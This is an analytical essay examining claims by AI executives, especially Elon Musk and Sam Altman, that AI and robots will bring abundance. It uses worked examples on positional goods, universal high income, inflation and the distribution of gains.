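# AI abundance and the claim that it would satisfy any desire

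## What abundance, need, want and sufficiency mean

Abundance is a state in which goods and services are plentiful and cheap. In the 2020s, leaders of AI companies and their investors came to favour the word for the world they expect advanced AI and robots to produce, where machines do most of the work and output far exceeds what human labour could achieve. They disagree about how far this abundance would extend, and often do not say. Some mean that nobody will go hungry or die for lack of a doctor, while others mean that anyone will be able to have anything.

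*We Are as Gods* (2026), Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler's book about living with abundance, opens with quotations from technology executives that include both promises. Bill Gates, the cofounder of Microsoft, looks forward to science and technology solving the world's greatest inequities. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, speaks of education, healthcare and opportunity for everyone. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, says that "everyone will have everything they want". Diamandis and Kotler present the quotations without distinguishing these claims. John Cassidy of *The New Yorker* writes that people in Silicon Valley have used the term "abundance" loosely since at least early 2024, when Anish Acharya, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published an article on how AI would bring about an era of abundance.

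The loose meaning of "abundance" matters because evidence that AI could meet basic needs is not enough to show that it could satisfy any desire. If the price of wheat fell by 90%, fewer people would starve, but the house with the best view in town still wouldn't hold any more people.

### The basic terms

A need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm or to take part in social life. Drinking water is a need, and so is a phone in a country where banks and employers deal with people only by phone. A want is anything a person desires, whether or not they need it. In *Scarcity*, a chapter of *The World After Capital*, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger gives the example that people need water but want champagne. Needs and wants only partly overlap. A thirsty hiker both needs and wants water, but a man who is afraid of needles may need a vaccination he does not want. Even a machine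 that granted every wish would therefore leave some needs unmet.

In the chapter *Needs*, Wenger warns against mistaking a need for one strategy of meeting it. Adults need between 1,500 and 3,200 calories a day, and meat is only one way to get them. This supports optimism about abundance, since technology can replace a costly strategy with a cheap one. But Wenger's list of needs also includes learning and meaning, and he rejects the psychologist Abraham Maslow's ranking, which puts food at the bottom and meaning at the top. He argues that a person alone in a spaceship would eventually die without meaning, just as they would without oxygen. It is not obvious what would produce meaning in the way that factories produce food.

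Many of the goods in dispute are elective goods, which people choose for reasons other than need, such as whiter teeth or a home with a sea view. Some goods are positional, meaning that their value to the owner depends on how they compare with what others have. A front-row seat in a theatre is worth more because most of the audience sits behind it, and adding rows at the back does not create more front-row seats.

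Saturation is the point at which people want no more of a good, or of goods in general. Restaurants can give away tap water because diners stop after a glass or two. Whether anyone reaches saturation for goods in general is much less clear. The marginal cost of a good is the cost of producing one more unit. A baker needs some flour, some heat and a few minutes to make one more loaf, while a publisher spends almost nothing to produce one more copy of an e-book. A marginal cost near zero does not by itself make a good free, since the publisher may still charge twelve dollars for that copy.

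### Four readings of abundance

Claims about abundance fall into four readings. On the needs reading, everyone has what they need, including enough food to stay healthy. On the affluence reading, everyone lives well and eats the kind of fresh, varied food that a comfortable household eats now. On the any-good reading, anyone can have any good or service, including any dish from any restaurant at any time. On the any-desire reading, every desire is satisfied, including the desire for the best table in town tonight.

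Each reading asks for more than the one before. A country could end hunger on porridge and lentils. It could go on to feed everyone well and still leave the tasting menu at a famous restaurant to people with money to spare. Perhaps robots will one day cook that menu in every kitchen on Earth for the cost of the ingredients. The best table in town would remain one table. If two parties want it tonight, one of them eats elsewhere, and a finer restaurant across the street would only change which table they compete for. (Strictly, the use of a table is a service too, so the any-good reading already fails if one takes "any" at its word. It makes most sense as a claim about things that machines can produce again and again.)

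Adel Daoud (2015), in *Scarcity and Artificial Scarcity*, an encyclopedia entry, offers a notation that makes the difference more exact. Write M for the means available, such as resources and goods, and E for the ends they serve, such as needs, wants and desires. Then:

- M < E is scarcity
- M = E, or nearly so, is sufficiency
- M > E is abundance

Whether a given M is abundant depends on what E contains. Suppose that a town of 1,000 people needs 2.5 million calories a day and its shops stock 3 million. The town has abundance if E contains only the need for calories, but with the same food it has scarcity if E also includes the wishes of 400 residents for steak tonight and the butcher has 50 steaks. E grows with each step from the needs reading towards the any-desire reading. At the last step it also includes ends that rule each other out, such as two parties' wishes for the same table, so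 no M is large enough to satisfy them all.

### Scarcity by need and scarcity by price

Wenger describes three stages: scarcity, sufficiency and abundance. A thing is scarce when there is too little of it to meet people's needs. On his blog, Continuations, he says that sufficiency arrives when there is enough to meet those needs, even if nobody has yet worked out how to do so. Abundance means "meeting human needs and wants", which he calls a much bigger and potentially unlimited set. Land is his example of sufficiency. The planet has enough for everyone's needs, but building homes and growing food still take a lot of physical resources, so housing and food are not abundant. Digital information is further along, because one more copy costs nothing.

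In Daoud's scheme, a society moves from sufficiency to abundance by acquiring more means for the same ends, while in Wenger's it has to satisfy a larger set of ends. Wenger also believes that humanity can reach abundance in the long run, which is impossible if wants have no limit. Either he expects wants to level off, or he has a weaker condition in mind, something like the fully automated production and "energy too cheap to meter" that he names as goals.

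A country can reach sufficiency in Wenger's sense while its people go hungry, because the term refers only to capacity. (Philosophers also use the word for the moral view that what matters is that everyone has enough.) Daoud, in *Advancing a research agenda of scarcity abundance and sufficiency* (2017), cites the economist Amartya Sen for the point that famines can arise even when there is enough food. Wenger is inconsistent about how to classify such a famine. His book counts food as scarce when people starve because producers have not grown enough of it or because nobody has made it available, but by the definition on his blog, the same country has reached sufficiency. He does complain that people confuse what technology could do with what actually happens. The same distinction applies to AI, since a forecast that it will multiply output is about capacity and does not establish who will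 have enough to eat.

Economists mostly use "scarce" in another way. In Wenger's summary, they call a thing scarce if its price is greater than zero. Resilience's *A question of scarcity* (2013) quotes a first-year textbook that introduces the idea with the sentence "Although we have boundless wants, our resources are limited." Claassen's *Scarcity* (2009) connects this view with Lionel Robbins, who in 1932 described economics as the study of how people allocate scarce means among competing ends. Those ends can include beauty or religious inspiration as well as bread, and the means to any of them can run short, so Robbins and most economists after him see scarcity as part of the human condition.

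Wenger objects that ownership can make anything scarce in the price sense. If a company owned the atmosphere and charged people to breathe, air would become scarce even though there was as much of it as before. An economist could answer that this case is unusual and that most prices reflect the labour and materials somebody has to give up. That seems right for bread but less so for e-books, which take almost no labour or materials to copy.

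For anyone judging forecasts about AI, though, the textbook definition has a worse defect. By assuming that wants are boundless, it rules out before any evidence comes in that a machine could end scarcity, however good the machine is. Under Wenger's definition, people could check whether scarcity had ended by counting those who lack food, water or shelter. Daoud also points out that the habit of seeing scarcity everywhere leads economists to overlook problems of excess, such as unemployment, which is an abundance of labour.

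### Earlier promises of abundance

According to Cassidy, Karl Marx was one of the first people to use the word "abundance" in an economic context. Marx's *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), which attacks the draft programme of a German workers' party, distinguishes an earlier and a higher phase of communist society. In the earlier phase, each worker receives a certificate for the hours worked, after deductions for such things as worn-out equipment, schools, health services and people unable to work, and draws from the common stock goods that took as many hours to make. Marx thought even this unfair, because if two people work the same hours, the one with more children ends up poorer. Only in the higher phase, when "all the springs of co-operative wealth flow more abundantly", can society give "to each according to his needs".

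In that slogan, Marx promised people what they needed rather than everything they wanted. This required plenty, but work would also have to become "life's prime want". He gave no test in the passage for what a person needs, which leaves room for a generous list. He also insisted that the way a society distributes consumer goods follows from who owns the means of production, so plenty in the hands of a few owners would not automatically reach everyone. Wenger has a related worry about automation. He expects growth to benefit the owners of capital more and more, and proposes a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, to spread the gains.

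The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) during a world depression, but his subject was the longer term. He predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He concluded that, without major wars or a major rise in population, the economic problem might be solved by then, or at least be "within sight of solution".

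Keynes's argument rests on a distinction between absolute and relative needs. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours' situation, and relative needs only if satisfying those needs lifts them above their neighbours. Keynes conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they". He thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, in the sense that they would then prefer to spend their remaining energy on "non-economic purposes".

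Keynes was making a claim about saturation. He said that people would stop choosing to spend their effort on getting more, not that they would have everything or want nothing more. His relative needs are, in the terms above, wants for positional goods, and he did not expect growth to satisfy them.

Keynes's essay presents the fifteen-hour week as a way to share out the remaining work among people who would otherwise miss it. Readers often remember it instead as a forecast of how little work anyone would have to do. Keynes dreaded the age of leisure because people had trained too long "to strive and not to enjoy", and he believed that for ages to come everybody would need some work to be content. He wrote that three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week "may put off the problem for ...".

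Keynes's hundred-year forecast ends in 2030, and full-time employees in rich countries still work well over thirty hours a week. His division of needs suggests one explanation, that people spend much of their higher income on relative needs. Working hours alone are not enough to confirm this, because people may also work long hours to pay for better medicine or because they like their jobs.

Diamandis and Kotler brought the word to a wide readership with *Abundance* (2012). Diamandis founded the X Prize Foundation, which runs prize competitions for inventors, and Kotler is a journalist. They begin with aluminium, which was once so hard to extract that Napoleon III gave the guests of honour at a banquet aluminium utensils while the others used gold. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found a way to extract it from its ore with electricity, and it became cheap enough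 to throw away. Diamandis and Kotler conclude that few resources are truly scarce and that most are merely inaccessible until somebody invents a way to reach them. This is persuasive as an account of metals, but part of what the guests of honour enjoyed was having something the other guests lacked, and a larger supply of aluminium could not give everyone that distinction.

The stated definition of abundance in Diamandis and Kotler's *Abundance* is modest. The first passage in Goodreads' *Abundance Quotes*, a collection that readers have copied from the book, promises "a life of possibility" rather than "a life of luxury". The Christian Science Monitor's review of *Abundance* describes an "Abundance Pyramid" with food, water and shelter at the base, then energy, education, communications and information, and freedom and health care at the top. Diamandis and Kotler thought all of it achievable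 within 25 years. A more critical *Review of Abundance* objects that "human needs" is a misleading abstraction because the speakers of the world's nearly 6,000 languages live in cultures with different priorities. This objection is probably stronger near the top of the pyramid, since cultures disagree more about schooling and freedom than about clean water.

Diamandis and Kotler go beyond the modest definition. In their first chapter, they promise goods and services once reserved for the wealthy to all "who need them. Or desire them." Including desire moves the promise from the needs reading to something close to the any-good reading. Soon afterwards they describe most of humanity experiencing "what only the affluent have access to today", which is the affluence reading, and they end the chapter by imagining nine billion people with clean water, nutritious food, affordable housing and other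 basics. Kotler also shifted between the affluence and needs readings in an interview with Kirkus Reviews. He first said that technology would let every human have "what only the very rich can have today", then later said that abundance was not about "Rolls-Royces and Trump Towers" but about bringing people to the point where they need not worry about basic needs.

In the 2026 sequel, *We Are as Gods*, Diamandis and Kotler hold that technology has kept the promise about basic needs, and Kotler's page for the book says "Abundance is here." Their summary of the evidence, *Technology Solved Scarcity*, reports that over the past two decades more than 200 million people escaped extreme poverty, more than a billion gained access to electricity and more than two billion gained safe drinking water. These gains are large, and they are the right kind of evidence for the needs reading. But these counts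 do not show how many people still go without, so they cannot support the title's claim that scarcity is solved.

In their more ambitious argument, they price the functions of a current smartphone at what comparable technology cost in the 1980s, roughly $7.1 million, and infer that nearly seven billion people have become multimillionaires, at least if wealth is measured by access to capabilities. (That number of owners is hard to reconcile with their own figure of about 5.5 billion people online.) The comparison is partly right, since a teenager's phone holds maps, a camera and an encyclopedia that would once have filled a room. But the teenager cannot trade the phone for the other things $7.1 million would buy, such as a house, a surgeon's services or the winning bid for the best table in town.

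## Elon Musk: robots that leave nothing to ask for

Elon Musk has said that AI and robots will satisfy every desire, while Diamandis and Kotler mostly promise everyone what the affluent have today. Musk's company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, and his company SpaceX owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. His forecast therefore also promotes his companies' products, which is a good reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it.

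### What Musk has promised since 2023

In November 2023, after a summit on AI safety, Musk held a public conversation with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. "There will come a point where no job is needed," he said, adding that people could still work for personal satisfaction. Taylor (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*, reports that he also predicted a "universal high income" in place of a universal basic income, and a future with "no scarcity of goods or services". That last phrase already fits the any-good reading. In the same conversation, Musk compared AI to a wish-granting genie and warned that stories about genies usually end badly.

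Musk returned to the subject in November 2025. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (2026), he told the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum that work in the future would be like growing vegetables in the backyard, which is harder than buying them but which some people enjoy. On *People by WTF*, Indian investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast, he said work would be optional in less than 20 years, perhaps as little as 10 or 15, and that money "disappears as a concept".

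Royle (2025), in *Bad luck, six-figure earners*, quotes Musk's reasoning about money, which shifts from wants to needs. Musk first imagines a future "where anyone can have anything", then says that money is no longer necessary if AI and robotics can "satisfy all human needs". But meeting every need would not give everyone whatever they want. Suppose machines have met every need in a coastal town, and 300 families want the 100 houses with a sea view. The town still has to choose among the families by price, queue, lottery or some other rule. Royle makes much the same point when she asks who would get the larger home in the better location.

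In January 2026 Musk went further, predicting on Diamandis's podcast *Moonshots* that AI and robots will "saturate all human desire", according to The Singju Post's transcript. This is the claim that abundance would satisfy any desire. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript of his appearance in Davos later that month, he first talked about global poverty and a very high standard of living for everyone. In response to the next question, he described robots so numerous that people would run out of things to ask them for.

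In July Musk told *The Economist* that the most likely outcome was an age "where anyone can have anything they can think of", though he admitted that this may sound preposterous (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026, a partial transcript of the interview). He also said that money would not matter in 2036. In *"Money won't matter in 2036" Elon Musk predicts*, Ramesh (2026) summarises the argument that people use money to get things like food, housing, transport and entertainment, and that machines will supply more of these than anyone can consume.

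Musk was more restrained outside the White House on 29 September 2026. He spoke of abundance in the affluence sense, with a universal high income and medical care for everyone in the world that would be better than anyone present could get, "including me". Six weeks later, at the annual conference of the investment firm Baron Capital, he again promised people whatever they might want. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity* (2026) reports him saying that a digital superintelligence could make a castle as a "side project". IT之家's *马斯克描绘AI时代的“童话”* (2026), a Chinese report of the same talk, adds that he promised enough energy for every need anyone on Earth could think of. Here "need" means "want", since people aren't seriously harmed by not having a castle.

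Over these three years, Musk has gone back and forth between claims about needs and claims about desires, sometimes within one answer. As a result, a forecast about food and medicine that many people find believable makes a forecast about castles seem more credible.

### Jobs that change and work that becomes optional

At the White House event, a reporter interrupted the promise of better medical care for everyone with "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk replied that jobs had always changed. Stanciuc (2026), in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*, recounts his example of "computer," which used to be a job. Whole buildings of people worked out bank interest by hand until digital machines took over, and nobody wants that work back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*, adds that Musk predicted that roles would evolve instead of mass job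 loss occurring, and that he cited President Trump's claims that unemployment had not risen and demand for workers was strong.

In January, Musk had used the same example to argue that companies run entirely by AI "will demolish companies that are not". He told Diamandis that one laptop with a spreadsheet outperforms a skyscraper full of human computers, and that nobody would want even one cell of that spreadsheet calculated by hand. He was then implying that human workers make a company less competitive, whereas in September he described clerks who had moved on to something better.

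Both accounts can be true if they describe different periods. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, interprets the September remarks to mean that demand for human labour could stay strong during the transition. Musk had also said in January that inertia would slow the replacement of workers, since people keep doing the same thing for quite some time.

But the human computers found other work because the machines that replaced them could do little besides arithmetic. If AI "will be able to do everything", as Musk told Sunak, a displaced clerk has no obvious next job. The reporter was asking about a world with robots and superintelligence, and the reply that fits Musk's earlier view is that nobody in that world will need a job to see a doctor. At Davos he had gone further and said abundance required the end of necessary work: "You can't have work that has to be done and amazing abundance for all."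 If jobs kept changing and people still needed them, then by Musk's own account the abundance would not have arrived.

### The Davos argument

The most explicit argument for Musk's forecast comes from Davos. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, asked whether the economic expansion would be broad or narrow. Musk answered that economic output is "the average productivity per robot times the number of robots". In symbols, with Y for output, q for average productivity and N for the number of robots:

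Y = q × N

He then predicted that robots would outnumber people, and concluded from this that goods and services would become so plentiful that "you won't be able to even think of something to ask the robot for".

The equation is true by definition, just as a bakery's output is the number of bakers times the loaves each one bakes. The questions that matter are how large q and N can become and whether a large Y would satisfy everyone.

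According to IT之家, Musk said at the Baron conference that a humanoid robot could be five times as productive as a person, because it works faster and needs no holidays, meals or toilet breaks. He estimated that 20 to 30 million robots could match the output of everyone now working in the United States. The upper estimate is roughly consistent with his productivity figure, since 30 million robots would do the work of 150 million people and the country has about 160 million workers.

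By the same figures, "more robots than people" would mean about 8 billion robots, each worth five workers, doing the work of 40 billion people. About 3.6 billion people work today, so the supply of labour would rise roughly elevenfold. If output rose in proportion, which assumes that materials, energy and land keep up, average output per person would go from about $14,000 a year to about $150,000. Shared evenly, that would deliver the affluence reading. But people who live on $150,000 a year today can still think of things to ask for.

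Musk expects much more than this. eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* quotes his prediction that output will be "several orders of magnitude higher" than today's. Even a hundredfold increase (two orders of magnitude) would take about nine robots for each person on Earth if each robot did the work of five people, which is his figure, or fewer if robots became more productive.

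No value of Y is large enough on its own, though, because the argument needs four premises that Musk does not state:

- Robots can make the good or perform the service that a person wants.
- The other inputs, such as energy, materials and land, grow along with the number of robots.
- People have access to what the robots produce.
- Wants do not grow as fast as output.

In January 2026 Optimus was doing simple tasks in Tesla's factory, and Musk expected it to do more complex ones by the end of the year and to be on sale to the public by the end of 2027. The economist Ioana Marinescu, in an interview with Fortune (2025), accepted full-scale automation as the future of labour but doubted his timeline, because of the limits of robotics and because workplaces were adopting AI more slowly than expected. Musk's examples at Davos, which include looking after children and elderly parents, raise a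 problem that more time and better engineering may not solve. A robot could bathe and feed an elderly mother very well, but if she wants a visit from her son, it cannot take his place.

Musk said at Davos that electrical power is the limiting factor for deploying AI, and that the industry might soon produce more chips than it could switch on. He proposes solar energy as the remedy. He estimated that panels covering an area of 100 miles by 100 miles could power the whole United States, and he plans to launch solar-powered AI satellites after that. This may well solve the energy shortage, but it would not add land in a particular place or determine how people would divide the energy available.

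Another of his predictions implies that energy will stay scarce. He told Diamandis that the future currency would "essentially just be wattage", and BFM.ru's *Илон Маск* (2026) reports that he was still saying in October that physical measures such as power and energy would replace money. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disagreed. People need a currency only when they must choose between things, so if watts serve as money, somebody will want more watts than they have.

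Fink pressed Musk on the premise that people would have access to this abundance. Musk expected access to be broad because AI companies "will seek as many customers as they possibly can", and because openly available models are only about a year behind the best private ones. This is a good answer for software, since a company that can serve one more user for a fraction of a cent has every reason to do so. But access can fail even where there is plenty of capacity, as medical care in the United States shows. Stanciuc notes that the country spent $14,775 per person on healthcare in 2024, nearly double the average for similarly rich countries, while about 26.7 million people had no health insurance throughout 2025. Robots could make treatment much cheaper, but someone would still have to decide that uninsured people get it.

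Musk gives no reason to think that people's wants will stay the same. Semafor objects that people never use new tools merely to keep things as they are, and that we shouldn't underestimate their ability "to invent new things to value". Musk himself, who briefly became the world's first trillionaire in June 2026, still wants a colony on Mars and, as he said at Davos, a real Starfleet. Diamandis predicted that desire would be saturated, but said in the same podcast that he would like to visit other planetary systems. Most people may want less than these two, but the claim was about all human desire.

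A narrower version of the argument is much more plausible. People do stop wanting more of particular goods, as diners do with tap water, and enough robots could bring many more goods to that point. Laundry, house cleaning, tutoring and garden furniture are good candidates. People would then have nothing left to ask for among the things robots can produce repeatedly.

### Universal high income

Musk has used the phrase "universal high income" since 2023 for payments, or their equivalent, that would let everyone live well without working. He contrasts it with a universal basic income, which would cover only essentials. He has said little about how it would work. When Diamandis asked him, he called it a good question and later said it was "not like I got this all figured out".

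He has since suggested three mechanisms. In January, his best guess was that prices would fall so far that people could have what they wanted. Diamandis proposed calling this "universal high stuff" and services, and insisted that it did not involve taxing and redistributing. In a post on 16 April 2026, Musk wrote that cheques from the federal government were the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that in July he again wanted governments to "issue people cheques", suggested that large-scale redistribution might be necessary, and said he was fine with paying "trillions in tax".

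These mechanisms would help different people. Falling prices do most for those who already have money. If a week's groceries drop from $200 to $2, a family with savings is much better off, but a man with no wages, savings or benefits still cannot buy them. Diamandis pointed out in January that somebody needs to have the means to buy what the machines make. Musk responded by recommending that people stop saving for retirement, because in 10 or 20 years it wouldn't matter. Cheques do solve the problem for people without wages. So do taxes on the owners of robots, provided that governments collect them while money still buys something, so a promise to pay trillions is worth less if money becomes irrelevant in 2036.

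Four days after the April post, Karl Widerquist replied in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* that Musk had given an old proposal a new name. Widerquist has campaigned for a basic income for decades. He uses "basic" to mean a floor of any height under people's other income, so to him a universal high income is a large basic income. Musk could answer that size matters because people behave differently with a payment that only prevents hunger than with one that pays for a comfortable life. Widerquist would probably agree, since he wants the highest payment an economy can sustain.

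Under his definition, everyone receives the payment, so if some people have other income too, those who live on the payment alone have the lowest income in the country, even if it is called "high". This need not matter for anything that robots can mass-produce, but families who live only on the payment will be the first to drop out of the bidding for the 100 houses with a sea view.

### Whether the cheques would cause inflation

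Critics of Musk's April post mostly objected that the cheques would drive up prices. He had anticipated this, writing that machines would raise output "far in excess of the increase in the money supply", which in his view rules out inflation. When Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, raised the objection in July, he gave the same answer, saying, according to Il Foglio (2026), that the money supply can grow without inflation as long as it grows more slowly than output, and that the problem would be deflation.

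A standard equation makes it possible to check this:

M × V = P × Q

M is the amount of money in the economy. V is its velocity, or how many times a year the average dollar changes hands to buy something. P is the price level and Q is the quantity of goods and services sold. Both sides measure the same total, since what buyers spend is what sellers receive. The price level is therefore M × V divided by Q. (Musk described prices to Diamandis as the ratio of output to the money supply, which is upside down, but he drew the right conclusion from it.)

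On an imaginary island with 1,000 tokens of money, each token changes hands five times a year, and the islanders buy 500 crates of goods. They spend 5,000 tokens, so a crate costs 10. The government then sends out cheques that triple the amount of money.

| Case | M | V | Q | Price of a crate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cheques | 1,000 | 5 | 500 | 10 |
| Robots multiply output by ten | 3,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 3 |
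| Output rises by only 1% | 3,000 | 5 | 505 | about 30 |
| Output rises tenfold, and people spend four times as fast | 3,000 | 20 | 5,000 | 12 |

Musk is right when robots multiply output by ten, because prices fall by 70% even though the government has tripled the money supply. He is also right to worry about deflation. Without any cheques, the price of a crate would fall from 10 tokens to 1, and an islander with a debt of 1,000 tokens would owe the equivalent of 1,000 crates instead of 100. The government could create up to 9,000 new tokens without pushing prices above their original level. Sending people newly created money is sensible under these conditions.

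The row with 1% growth uses MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, reported by Kanchwala, that AI will add only about 1% to the economy by 2035. This may be much too low, but the row shows what happens if the cheques go out before robots have raised output. Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance minister, expects something similar. Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses* quotes him as saying that output will not outrun money or demand and that the policy "will bankrupt any government that attempts it". A government that pays in its own currency can always issue more, so the danger is inflation rather than bankruptcy.

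In the last row, output grows much faster than the money supply, as Musk requires, but prices still rise by 20% because people spend their money sooner. His rule leaves out velocity, even though he has given people a reason to spend faster by telling them not to bother saving for retirement. A fourfold jump in velocity would be extreme, but a population that took his advice would push prices up.

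The equation also treats everything on the island as one kind of good, and the result changes once some goods are fixed in supply. Suppose that the islanders originally spend their 5,000 tokens on two things. They buy 300 crates at 10 tokens each and rent 100 seaside homes at 20 tokens a year each. Robots then increase the number of crates tenfold, to 3,000, but cannot add any seaside homes. The cheques triple total spending to 15,000 tokens, and the islanders go on spending 60% of it on crates and 40% on homes:

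- Crates: 9,000 tokens ÷ 3,000 crates = 3 tokens each, down from 10
- Homes: 6,000 tokens ÷ 100 homes = 60 tokens each, up from 20

Whether this counts as inflation depends on which purchases are compared. The 300 crates and 100 homes the islanders used to buy have risen in price by 38%, from 5,000 tokens to 6,900. The 3,000 crates and 100 homes they buy now cost 15,000 tokens, less than half the 32,000 they would have cost at the old prices. A statistician could honestly report either figure, but neither would help an islander who wants a seaside home, because the rent has risen from the value of 2 crates to that of 20 and there are still only 100 homes.

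Widerquist accepts that Musk's prediction is possible, but he does not think a country can rely on it to pay for an income "year-after-year-after-year". The government would eventually have to discourage spending by wealthier people, and he considers a well-targeted tax the best tool for this. If output on the island stops growing at 5,000 crates and the government keeps adding 3,000 tokens a year, then with velocity at 5, the price of a crate rises from 3 tokens to 6 the next year and 9 the year after.

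This is a particular difficulty for Musk because he predicts that desire will saturate. Once people want no more goods, sales stop growing, and output no longer grows to absorb new money. His best answer, which he gave *The Economist*, is that he would accept very high taxes. Taxes move existing money from some people to others, so the money supply does not have to grow each year. But a universal high income funded by taxes depends on who owns the robots and whether a government can make those owners pay.

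### Who would receive the gains

Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, broadly shares Musk's view of what the technology can do. When Musk said that money wouldn't matter in 2036, Khosla added a condition: "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, explains that Khosla sees the technology and the political will to distribute its benefits as two separate problems. In a 2024 essay, Khosla warned that AI could lead to an "economic dystopia" in which wealth concentrates at the top while intellectual and physical labour lose their value. His proposed remedy is a universal basic income.

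Ownership would matter more than it does now if robots did all the work. Suppose an economy produces goods worth 100, of which workers receive 60 in wages and owners of capital receive 40. If robots then replace all the workers and output rises to 1,000, no one earns wages, and the whole 1,000 goes to the people who own the robots and the other inputs. This is the most extreme form of what Wenger worries about, that automation will favour the owners of capital.

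The best argument for Musk's optimism rests on the same numbers. With growth this large, a tax of only 10% would raise 100, enough to pay the former workers more than their old wages while leaving the owners with 900. But the former workers would depend entirely on that tax. When they earned wages, they could strike, and employers who needed them had to listen. Once nobody needs their labour, they can rely only on their votes and whatever sympathy the owners feel.

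Musk's own answer to distribution is competition. If many companies make robots and AI, each has to cut its prices to win customers, and the savings go to buyers. This is how the benefits of cheaper televisions reached most households. Competition would also limit the profits of robot makers, quite possibly including Tesla. Semafor may take those profits too much for granted when it calls the proposal the least Musk can do, given how much money Optimus could make him. But competition would not limit the income of people who own what robots cannot multiply, such as well-placed land, or provide money to people with nothing to sell.

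Widerquist thinks the last half-century shows what to expect. Automation and growth did not cause lasting mass unemployment in the United States, he writes, but most of the benefits went to the top 1%, while other people's pay stagnated and rent, education and medical care became harder to afford. Economists disagree about how much the top gained, partly because they count taxes and government benefits differently. A defender of Musk could also say that growth of a few percent a year is a poor guide to a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

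Widerquist also calculates, with the economist Jack Rossbach, that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would have cost over 9% of national output fifty years ago and would cost 2.67% today. Growth has made meeting basic needs far more affordable, as one would expect from Musk's argument, but the country has still not adopted the policy.

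## Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis: cheap intelligence and cheap energy

Musk's forecast starts from the number of robots. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, put more weight on production costs. Both expect AI to make thinking cheap and to help make energy cheap, and infer that many other things will then become cheap too. This inference can be checked with arithmetic, because a price is largely the sum of what a producer pays for labour, energy, materials and land.

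### Altman's argument from 2021 to 2026

Altman (2021) made this argument in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Moore's law is the observation that the computing power a given sum could buy doubled roughly every two years for several decades. Altman asked readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years. After twenty years, a $400,000 house would cost about $390.

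Altman thought this possible because labour is the main cost at many stages of production. In his example, robots build a house "on land you already own", using solar power and materials they mine and refine on site. The house then costs little more than renting the robots, and if other robots make those robots, the rent falls too. This is a good argument about construction, but it leaves out the price of land by assuming that the buyer already owns some.

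Altman knew that land was an exception. He named companies and land as the two main sources of future wealth, and proposed that the United States tax both at 2.5% of their value each year and divide the proceeds among all adults. He valued large and small companies together at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double in a decade but lose 15% because of the tax. A 2.5% tax on the resulting $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults (Altman gives $13,500). More than a third of the money would come from land, so the payment would grow partly because land had become more expensive.

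In 2021 Altman mostly promised enough wealth "for everyone to have what they need". He made a larger claim in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he calls intelligence and energy the two fundamental limits on human progress and expects both to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With both and good governance, he writes, "we can theoretically have anything else."

Altman describes two ways progress could reinforce itself. People might have to make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, but those robots could then dig up minerals, drive trucks and run the factories that make more robots, chips and data centres. As machines take over building data centres, the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of the electricity it uses. He says that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, about as much as an oven uses in a little over one second. At 17 cents per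 kilowatt-hour, roughly what American households pay, a dollar covers the electricity for about 17,000 queries.

By March 2026 Altman was describing the goal as intelligence "too cheap to meter", which he imagined companies selling as a utility, like water or electricity (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the same promise about electricity in 1954, but homes still have electricity meters. Meters also limit how much people use, which would matter for AI if Altman is right that "people will always want more compute if it's cheaper", as he told the economist Tyler Cowen (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025).

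Altman also said in March that gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, might plummet in a "forever deflationary world". This could happen even as people got more of everything. If a bakery sells 1,000 loaves at $4, it adds $4,000 to GDP. If it later sells 5,000 loaves at 50 cents, it adds only $2,500, although its customers have five times as much bread. Statisticians try to correct for this by also measuring output at constant prices. As with the falling prices Musk expects, a household gains only if its income falls more slowly than prices.

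### What "theoretically" and "good governance" concede

Altman uses the word "theoretically", so he is claiming only that something would be possible, not that people will get it. A city with cheap robots and power could build a clinic on every street, but neighbours might block the clinics, or the council might spend the money on a stadium.

Altman promises much less than "anything else" in his more specific forecasts. A few months before *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that many goods would become dramatically cheaper, while the prices of luxury goods and a few limited resources such as land "may rise even more dramatically". He told Cowen that he would be very disappointed if food were not cheaper within a decade. He also expected people to spend less on healthcare, because cures and cheap treatments would replace expensive care for chronic illness. But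 he said housing looked "super hard", and he expected status goods to become more expensive because people want them to be. These forecasts describe abundance on the affluence reading, with housing as a large exception.

Altman predicts in *The Gentle Singularity* that people will find "new things to want" and that their expectations will rise as quickly as what technology can do. Musk, by contrast, expects people to run out of wishes. If Altman is right, people in 2040 could have far more than people have today and be no closer to having everything they want.

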